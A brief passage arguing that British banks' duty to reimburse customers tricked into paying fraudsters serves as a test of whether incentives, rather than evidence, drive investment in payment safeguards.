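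British banks must reimburse most customers tricked into paying fraudsters, and this duty is a test of how much incentives matter. If weak incentives are a major obstacle to building safeguards, banks should have put more effort into stopping such payments since the duty began, even though they have no more evidence about them than before.
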